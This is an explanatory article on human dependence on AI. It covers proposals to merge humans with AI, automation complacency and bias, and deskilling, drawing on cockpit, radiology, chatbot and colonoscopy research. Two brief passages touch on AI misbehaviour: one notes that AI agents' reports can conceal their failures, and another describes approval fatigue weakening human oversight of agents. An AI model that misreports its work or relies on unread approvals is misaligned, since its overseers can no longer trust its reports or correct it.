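# Human dependence on AI and the loss of individual agency

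## The argument that merging makes a person a part of something else

Dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) means being unable to do something, or to do it well, without an AI's help. It can be slight, as with a spelling checker, or it can affect how someone plans a day, forms an opinion or chooses a medical treatment. Some founders of technology companies expect it to end in a merger, with a person and an AI coupled so closely that they work as one system. Critics answer that the person in such a system would no longer decide anything. The dispute matters for how people want to live and also for AI safety, because many plans for controlling AI depend on a human who can review its output and disagree with it.

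### The proposal

The best-known case for merging is *The Merge*, a short 2017 essay by Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Altman guessed that humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade, or work out what a successful merger looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Arena's *The Silicon Man* traces the image to a 2014 tweet by Elon Musk, who hoped that humanity would turn out to be more than a bootloader.

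Altman wants a merger because he fears conflict. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it is better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He also thought the process had begun, since phones already direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He thought people could merge by plugging electrodes into their brains or, without surgery, could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

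Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build the electrodes. The company makes a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Its website says its mission is to "restore autonomy" to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Musk's own reasons go beyond medicine. In a 2018 interview with Axios, published as *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he compared humanity's prospects with those of the other primates, which humans, as the cleverer species, had pushed into small corners of the world. He also said a merger would stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence. A year later, Vice reported, he added that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a fast enough interface they could "go along for the ride" and merge if they chose. By 2024 he was emphasizing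 speed. In the interview printed as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that to an AI communicating in terabits per second, talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree". Whether a faster link would leave the person in charge is a separate and disputed question.

Altman is now a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs, a company in the field that launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the lab's long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The lab plans to read brain activity with ultrasound, using proteins that attach to neurons and strengthen the signal. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* notes that most of the necessary technology does not exist in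 a form that could be used in a medical device, and co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

So the companies promise people more agency. The critics say that the same product would take it away.

### The reply, step by step

Versions of this argument appear in many places. Fortune (2022) pointed out that Musk wants a two-way link, which superintelligent machines could use to control humans as easily as humans could use it to stay dominant. An essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likens Altman's "one team" to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs individuals into a single mind. The argument has no single author, and parts of it are older than the computer.

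1. A joint system is directed by whichever part governs its information and its decisions.
2. As AI improves, that part will be the AI.
3. A person who no longer directs is a component of an agent and is no longer an agent.
4. So merger, or deep enough dependence, ends individual agency.
5. So people should keep human and AI judgement separate.

This fear is different from the fear of replacement. The Nation (2026), for instance, reads Altman's essay as a sign that he does not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long. In the five steps, humans are still present and busy, but they no longer make the decisions.

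The argument depends largely on what "agent" and "component" mean, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a driver uses satellite navigation to visit her sister. The device picks every turn, but she formed the aim, and if she had decided to stay at home, the car would not have moved. She therefore has agency, the capacity to form aims, decide and act so that what happens depends on one's own decisions. After some years she can no longer find the way without the device. She now depends on it and would be stranded if its battery died, but while it works she still goes where she chooses.

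Now suppose the device begins to suggest stops, and she falls into the habit of eating at restaurants that paid for the suggestion. She chooses, drives and eats, all quite effectively. What has slipped is her autonomy, which means governing oneself by values and reasons that are one's own. (Neuralink's "autonomy" is closer to independence, the ability to do things without a carer.)

A sub-component is a part that behaves as the larger system needs and does not direct that system. If a navigation service manages traffic for a whole city and sends a driver the slow way round to keep the main road clear, she is serving as a sub-component while she follows that route. This is a mild case, since she can ignore the instruction and still picks the destination. A courier is much closer to being a sub-component when dispatch software sets his stops, their order and the minutes he may spend at each.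 He still steers the van, but only because every known alternative costs more.

### Marx's linkages and Licklider's helpers

Karl Marx described workers much like the courier in *The Fragment on Machines*, a section of his notebooks from 1858. He argued that a hand tool does nothing without the worker's skill, but that in an automatic factory the skill has moved into the machinery and the workers are "merely its conscious linkages". The machinery's movement regulates what they do, "and not the opposite". Although Marx was writing about cotton-mill technology, the passage contains the first and third steps of the argument more or less in full.

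Marx also borrowed from earlier writers. He copied out a complaint by the reformer Robert Owen that manufacturers treated people as "a secondary and subordinate machine", and *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* finds the idea that machines can turn knowledge against workers in William Thompson, an earlier utopian socialist. *Marx against Marx* argues that the main theme of the *Fragment* is fixed capital, meaning the plant and machinery an owner has invested in. It would therefore be a mistake to read the *Fragment* as a theory of minds and machines.

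That correction matters for the merger debate because Marx did not blame the machine itself. He wrote that machinery makes the worker dependent only in so far as it is capital and the worker relates to it as a wage-worker. Under other arrangements, he thought, the same machinery could shorten the working day and free people for their own development, and in one passage he describes the worker stepping aside from production to become its "watchman and regulator". If he was right, the argument's second step is mistaken about the cause. A person would become a component because of who owns the system and what they run it for, and the machine's intelligence would be secondary. A fairly unintelligent app can do this to a courier, while a highly intelligent AI might not do it to its user if it answered only to that user.

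In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider borrowed the phrase "mechanically extended man" for older systems in which the operator supplies the initiative and direction and the machine only extends the operator's arm or eye. He saw that some large computer systems had reversed this relationship. Their designers had tried to automate everything and fallen short, and the remaining operators did the work that could not feasibly be automated. Licklider called these systems, in which the operators were there "more to help than to be helped", "humanly extended machines".

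Licklider wanted neither. His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, the wasp needs the tree to eat, and neither controls the other. People would set the goals, pose the questions and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He wanted this because he had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding papers, converting figures, plotting graphs. Worse, his choice of problems had depended, to an embarrassing extent, on whether the clerical work was feasible. The five steps leave out the possibility that working without an aid can also take decisions away from a person.

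But he did not expect the arrangement to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he thought the period before then might last fifteen years, or ten, or five hundred.

### Which steps are facts, which are definitions and which are values

The first step, that the part governing a joint system's information and decisions directs the system, is partly true by definition, since directing a system means settling its decisions. But the step treats control of information and control of decisions as the same thing. In the car, the device governs nearly all the information about the route, but the driver still governs where the car goes. Whether control of information brings control of decisions is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how often people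 check the device's information against what they see around them. OpenAI's announcement gives the critics some support. The company expects the software in a brain-computer interface to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals", and the noisier the signal, the more of the final action comes from the software.

The second step, that the directing part will be the AI, is a forecast, and Musk has offered a reason to doubt it. In the Fridman interview, he described the human cortex, which thinks and plans, as much smarter than the limbic system, the older circuitry behind appetite and emotion. Yet he said the cortex spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy, and suggested that humans might similarly be a "source of will" for AI. The comparison shows that the smartest part of a system need not set its aims, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI. The cortex and limbic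 system evolved together in one body and die together, and nothing comparable ties an AI to its user. An AI could also serve a person's wants without leaving the decisions to that person, as a dog's owner can work to make it happy while making every important decision for it.

The third step is the conceptual claim that a person who no longer directs is a component and so no longer an agent, which is too strong as it stands. A violinist does not direct her orchestra, but she is still an agent because she chose to join, can leave, and has a life outside it. The step needs a further condition, that the joint system takes in so much of the person's life that nothing is left outside it. The standard example from biology is the mitochondrion, which was once a free-living bacterium and is now a part of other cells. Whether anything similar could happen to a human being is a question of fact.

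If those three hold, the fourth follows, though "deep enough" hides a threshold that the argument does not locate. (The philosopher Susan Schneider's objection to merging is a different one, that the person who goes in may not be the person who comes out.)

The fifth step, a moral and practical recommendation, does not follow from the fourth alone. It also requires that individual agency be worth more than whatever a merger would bring, and that separation would in fact protect it. Some advocates of merger would dispute the first premise, or at least shift the discussion from individuals to humanity. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses doubt that people will keep a *collective* grasp on the world without some fusion of man and machine. Musk spoke in 2020 of a future controlled by the combined will of the people of Earth, as reported in CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled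 By “Combined Will Of The People”* (2020). A collective can gain power while each of its members loses it, so both sides could be right. The recommendation also has some support that does not depend on the first four steps. Two judges who reach their views separately each have a chance of catching the other's mistakes, which would be useful even if merged humans remained agents in every sense.

### Two routes

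Altman's electrodes and his chatbot are different routes to merger, and the argument fares differently on each.

Physical merging is still rare. By October 2026 only about a hundred people in the world had received an implanted interface in a clinical trial, at least 21 of them with Neuralink's device, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). What these people can now do counts against inferring a loss of agency from dependence alone. Noland Arbaugh, the first Neuralink patient, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and used a screen with a stick held in his mouth. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE* magazine, describes how the implant he received in January 2024 was meant to let him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. He relies completely on the device for this, but his decisions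 now affect more of what happens around him.

Arbaugh's implant records from his brain. An interface that also writes to the brain would raise a harder problem, because it might change what a person wants without first showing them anything they could inspect and refuse.

When a person merges with AI by gradually relying on it more, there is no operation, no consent form and no specific date when it happens. Altman observed that gradual processes are hard to notice. The AI influences the user through words on a screen, which the user is free to reject.

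The routes have recently begun to meet. In the autumn of 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which had taken away his movement and speech. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, described the prototype they tried there. The man says "Hey, Neuralink" in his head and frames a task, and Grok, an AI agent from Musk's AI company, takes over the computer and carries it out. Kowal (2026), in *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować*, reported that he can also place telephone calls. He chooses the task and Grok chooses the clicks, which he would have to choose himself if he were using a cursor. This is almost exactly Licklider's division of labour, and an enormous gain for this man. What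 the computer does remains his decision as long as he follows what Grok is doing and stops it when it goes wrong.

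## Automation complacency: why people stop checking reliable machines

People can stop a machine when it goes wrong only if they are watching it, and the better it works, the less they watch. Psychologists call it automation complacency when someone checks an automated system less than its error rate warrants. They first studied it in cockpits and control rooms, long before chatbots. It matters for the first step of the argument against merging, which depends on how often people check what a machine tells them.

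### How checking fades

An insurance clerk who approves claims after an AI has assessed them might open every file in her first weeks and keep finding that the AI was right. Each check takes three minutes and changes nothing, and her own cases are piling up, so she begins to read only the AI's summaries. Eventually a bad claim gets through. The claimant doesn't report the mistaken payment, so the clerk never hears of it. Because the AI's record still looks perfect to her, she reads the next summaries a little faster.

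*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments up to that time, explained complacency by where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. On this account, the clerk need not be lazy to stop checking. She directs her attention where it seems to achieve something, and checking a machine that is nearly always right seems to achieve little.

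Unlike complacency, which is a failure to check, automation bias is a fault in the decision. People show automation bias when they follow an automated recommendation against other evidence, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An insurance clerk who approves a claim because the AI did, without opening the file, is complacent. If she opens it, sees that the accident happened before the policy began, and still approves the claim because the AI did, she shows automation bias. The two can be hard to tell apart because a person may look straight at contrary evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part in both. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

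Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated complacency from automation bias in an experiment reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. People diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that worked perfectly for several rounds. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and gave a wrong diagnosis to another. Both groups did worse than before, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. The people whose aid disappeared at least knew that they had to diagnose the fault themselves.

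### One error in 200 cases

Some invented but plausible numbers show why the clerk's habit is hard to break. Suppose the AI is wrong about one claim in 200, and she notices four in five of its errors when she checks carefully. At three minutes a claim, 200 checks take ten hours, so she works twelve and a half hours for every error she catches. If her time costs $40 an hour, that is $500 per error. An employer who loses $80 on a typical bad claim would waste money by having her check everything, but if the typical loss is $5,000, checking saves ten times what it costs.

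The two situations look identical from her desk. Even if she checks 100 files with full attention, there is a 61 per cent chance that they contain no errors. If she then starts opening only one file in ten, she will check 20 out of 200 claims and have a 10 per cent chance of opening the single bad one.

Now suppose a software update quadruples the AI's error rate, to one claim in 50. There is still about a two-in-three chance that none of her next 20 files will contain an error. To notice the change quickly, she would have to go back to checking far more files than her experience seems to justify.

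### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator whose only job is to watch is no safer than the clerk, who has other work, even though nothing competes for the operator's attention. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Like Licklider, she saw that designers leave operators with whatever they could not automate, but she also asked whether people could do that work.

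Automation leaves operators with two jobs, watching the system and taking over when it fails. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) cited experiments going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has broken. Managers can require operators to write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

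Watching has another difficulty that better discipline would not solve. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. Bainbridge asked how people whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions could know which of the computer's decisions to accept, and called this "an impossible task". She thought the operator could at most judge, at some general level, whether the decisions looked acceptable.

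Taking over from an automated system is also hard. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. He is also out of practice, and he needs more skill than usual because a process that has gone wrong calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, might need the greatest investment in training, even if a company bought them to save on staff.

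She also mentioned a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it. An operator who knows he can take over has a tolerable job, but one who only watches is bored while carrying a lot of responsibility.

### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the final report by the French accident investigators, the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected.

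The co-pilot flying the aircraft said he had the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and in less than a minute it had left the range of conditions in which it could fly. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognize the stall either. Four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, and everyone on board died.

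The original fault was small, with the left speed display wrong for 29 seconds. The written procedure called for suitable settings of pitch and thrust, but the BEA thought the crew probably never understood that they had a "simple" loss of airspeed readings. The co-pilot in the left seat had 4,479 hours on this type of aircraft, but neither co-pilot had any in-flight training in handling an aircraft manually at high altitude, and the BEA noted that manual flying at that height was practically non-existent in ordinary service. Almost none of their thousands of hours of experience involved the task they suddenly had to do, which is very close to what Bainbridge had described 26 years earlier.

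There may also have been some automation bias. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times. When the long stall warning began, the bars indicated a slight nose-up movement, although the aircraft needed its nose down. The BEA thought the pilot was probably trying to follow the bars.

Air France 447 is a weaker example of cockpit complacency than some retellings suggest. The autopilot disconnected with a warning that the pilots noticed at once, so they did not neglect to check it. The aircraft's design also contributed to the accident. The displays did not identify the airspeed fault, and the stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it started again when the pilot correctly pushed the nose down.

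The clerk's kind of complacency is easier to see among people on the ground. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before, and the cases the BEA studied suggested that crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for it. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. None of these aircraft had strayed far from its path, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities regarded the procedure as adequate protection. Because there had been no accidents, they did not find out that crews weren't using it.

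### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

An accident happens once and has many causes, but in an experiment researchers can control when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The researchers had chosen these grades themselves but presented them as an AI's. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

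When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all graded about 80 to 82 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers got about 20 per cent right, the moderately experienced about 25 per cent and the very experienced 45.5 per cent. Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced readers misgraded more than a third of the images they would otherwise have got right. These readers had seen only ten suggestions before the errors began, so the effect evidently does not take months of reliable performance to develop.

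The researchers did not compare these results with how the same radiologists read without any AI, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, so some of the images may just have been hard to read. The experiment also doesn't show how good AI was at reading mammograms in 2023, let alone now, because no AI took part.

Dratsch said in a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that the team hoped to use eye tracking next to see how radiologists reach their decisions. A more recent eye-tracking study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, fits the attentional account well. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have missed many of them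 by not looking properly, rather than by forming an opinion and then deferring to the AI.

### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Unlike a mammography aid, which gives a grade, a chatbot gives an answer with fluent reasons for it, so a user can adopt its whole line of thought. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a particular mental task but keeps control of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students doing mathematics, makes a similar distinction between a calculator that does the arithmetic and a chatbot that can do the thinking.

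Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, confidently explained, to others.

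People with access to ChatGPT consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with ChatGPT answered 71.0 per cent correctly where it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent where it was set to be wrong. Access to ChatGPT also raised people's confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, and confidence did not fall reliably among those who had received more wrong answers.

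The 79.8 per cent figure calls for caution because participants had no reason to suspect that someone had rigged the chatbot, and no feedback from which to find out. In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group. People can evidently check a chatbot's answers when they have a motive and can see their mistakes.

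Participants still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, even though they had been watching it fail. They scored 45.5 per cent on the questions where it was set to be wrong, while people under the same incentives scored 64.2 per cent on a single question they had to answer without it. One question per person is a weak baseline, but the gap of almost 19 points is large.

In another set of experiments, people could choose not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice took this option less often, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. If it is, the damage would be harder to notice, because most of the answers people gave would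 be correct.

People may also have trouble reporting that they have stopped judging. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports that software engineering students gave up judgement over what the AI was doing, and that some found this distressing. The study's ready-made survey questions didn't detect this. It emerged only when the students described their experience in their own words, in open answers and group discussions. An employer who uses a tick-box survey about AI use could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

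AI agents, which carry out a series of actions rather than just answering, give people more to check and less time to check it, and a person can become complacent within an afternoon. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which the agent keeps asking for permission to continue and the user keeps granting it, eventually without reading the requests. Experienced programmers develop shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't measure how much oversight declines.

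### When less checking is sensible

But the clerk may be right. Complacency means checking *too little* for the error rate, and a good enough machine may need very little checking. Her own mistakes also count. Suppose that when she checks carefully, she wrongly objects to one good claim in 50. In 200 claims, she will correct 0.8 of an error on average and introduce about four new ones. If her word is final, careful checking raises the number of errors from one to more than four, so she would do better to approve everything.

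Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. Their results support this more strongly than the term "surrender" might suggest. In the first experiment, people with access to ChatGPT scored about 51 per cent when the two kinds of question are weighted equally, five points better than those working alone, even though the experimenters had made it give wrong answers about half the time. If people kept using it in the same way, it would have had to be wrong on roughly 64 per cent of the questions before they scored worse than those working alone.

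This is a good argument against letting a weaker judge overrule a stronger one, but not as good an argument against checking. When the clerk objects, a colleague could review the claim. That would catch most of the real errors but require four unnecessary reviews, which is too many for a minor claim but well worth it to avoid missing a cancer. A less accurate judge can also be useful if she tends to make mistakes on different cases from the machine.

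The argument also assumes that the person knows how accurate the machine currently is on this kind of case. She learned that by checking. If she stopped checking in the spring, by autumn she is relying on the spring's error rate, though the software and the claims may both have changed. Agents' reports can also conceal their failures, as in work cited by Mitchell and colleagues, so a clean record that consists largely of an agent's own reports is poor evidence that it has worked well.

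Other people may be counting on her as well. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act makes effective human oversight a main protection against the risks of AI systems. A company might accept a system that is wrong once in 200 cases because a person reviews its output, while that person hardly reviews it because the system is so rarely wrong. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but together they can let errors through without anyone having decided to.

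How much agency the clerk has lost depends on how she came to defer. If she looked at the error rate, chose to open one file in ten and would open more if errors increased, then the AI makes most of the judgements under her policy. Shaw and Nave warn that users may not know when or why they have deferred. A clerk who doesn't know this has no policy to revise, and if the AI began to approve claims she would have refused, she would still sign them.

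## Deskilling: how unused skills fade and new ones fail to form

The insurance clerk who stopped opening files could start again tomorrow, but after five years of approving claims from summaries, she may no longer see what is wrong with a file. Regaining that skill takes longer than starting to pay attention again, as Bainbridge saw with out-of-practice plant operators.

The clerk's problem is deskilling, the decline of a person's skill because a machine now does the task. A trainee may never learn to assess claims if the AI assesses every one from her first day, which is called never-skilling. She may also learn the AI's errors. If it wrongly treats claims from one postcode as suspicious, and she learns the job by studying its verdicts, she will suspect those claimants even when the system is down.

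### Practice, effort and feedback

People can do a task better with AI while learning less about how to do it themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on an old distinction in psychology between performance, which is how well someone does during practice, and learning, which is what remains after a delay and in new conditions. Practice that feels hard often produces more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly, because people learn partly through the effort of recalling things and of noticing and correcting mistakes.

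A trainee who assesses an insurance claim by hand has to remember the policy's exclusions and commit to a decision. If she misreads a date, her supervisor sends the file back a week later. When an AI writes the assessment, she doesn't attempt it herself, so her supervisor has no mistakes of hers to correct.

But making the work harder does not always help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues found that novices given only prompts to reflect on their work often failed to act on them. Students given direct advice had roughly three times the odds of revising. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication themselves while an AI judged and guided their attempts. Participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to lift an average performer above about five-sixths of the others.

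Bastani and colleagues tested two ways of tutoring with GPT-4 in a randomized trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who could ask it for anything did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later unaided exam. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no detectable deficit in the exam. A fairly simple change to the software may therefore prevent the harm, though the trial could have missed a deficit.

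### Learning a new skill with AI

Working programmers are an interesting test because they already know how to learn new programming tools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

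Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, gives average quiz scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the second figure should probably be nearer 65. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI users did not save a significant amount of time.

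Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. The seven people who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. The three who asked for explanations along with the code averaged 68 per cent, and the two who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. The four who handed over all the coding averaged only 39 per cent, and the four who began with questions but drifted into handing it over averaged 35 per cent. The four who kept asking the AI to find and fix their bugs had the lowest average, 24 per cent, and were also the slowest.

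These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked good questions may have been better learners already. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in about an hour. Still, the random assignment makes the overall gap good evidence of never-skilling on a small scale. It was hard to keep the group without AI from using it. In the first pilot, 35 per cent used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot, despite a stricter warning.

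Results from other trials differ on whether AI help harms or improves later unaided performance. Fan reports that Liu and colleagues found harm in trials with 1,222 people, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower. But Contractor and Reyes, in a supervised experiment with 211 people, found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

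AI may be harmless as long as the person does the thinking, but no trial has randomly assigned people to think. Researchers can assign the software or access to it, and people then decide how to use it. For example, in the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. The help may have held them back, or the weaker solvers may have been the ones who asked for it.

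The larger studies have the same weakness, but they cover years of ordinary use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-reliant practice went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had qualified for the main international student contests. The study's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work Fan also reviews, analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do. Their scores on supervised tests of retention fell, while their unsupervised scores rose.

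Kosmyna and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). The people who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting from their own essays, and signals from different parts of their brains were less closely connected during the task. Neither result is very surprising, because people remember sentences less well if they did not compose them, and a brain doing less of a task will probably show less activity related to it. To show lasting harm, the researchers would have to find a difference when the same people later worked unaided, and only 18 came back for a session in which they switched conditions. The recordings are evidence of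 less engagement during the writing, but they do not show damage to the brain.

### Accountants and endoscopists

Testing for deskilling requires a different kind of study, in which people who already have a skill must work without the tool. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes such a case, found by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila. A group of accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case shows that ordinary software can cause deskilling, over a much longer period than any of the AI experiments have covered, but one group of accountants cannot show how common this is.

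The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It ran only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

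This observational study had no comparison group of clinics that had never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

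Chance may also have played a part. The clinics with the highest detection rates before the AI arrived had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had just had an unusually good few months. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while that of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The most puzzling result is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients when they used the AI. An earlier trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original 28.4 per cent to about 34. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

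Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it, which sounds more like complacency carried over from working with AI. The doctors may also have picked up a bad habit. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while software was looking for growths. A doctor who kept looking that way with the software off would miss growths they still knew how to recognize.

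Later studies have not reproduced the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3 per cent before AI to 27.2 per cent after it for experienced doctors, and from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent for inexperienced doctors. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

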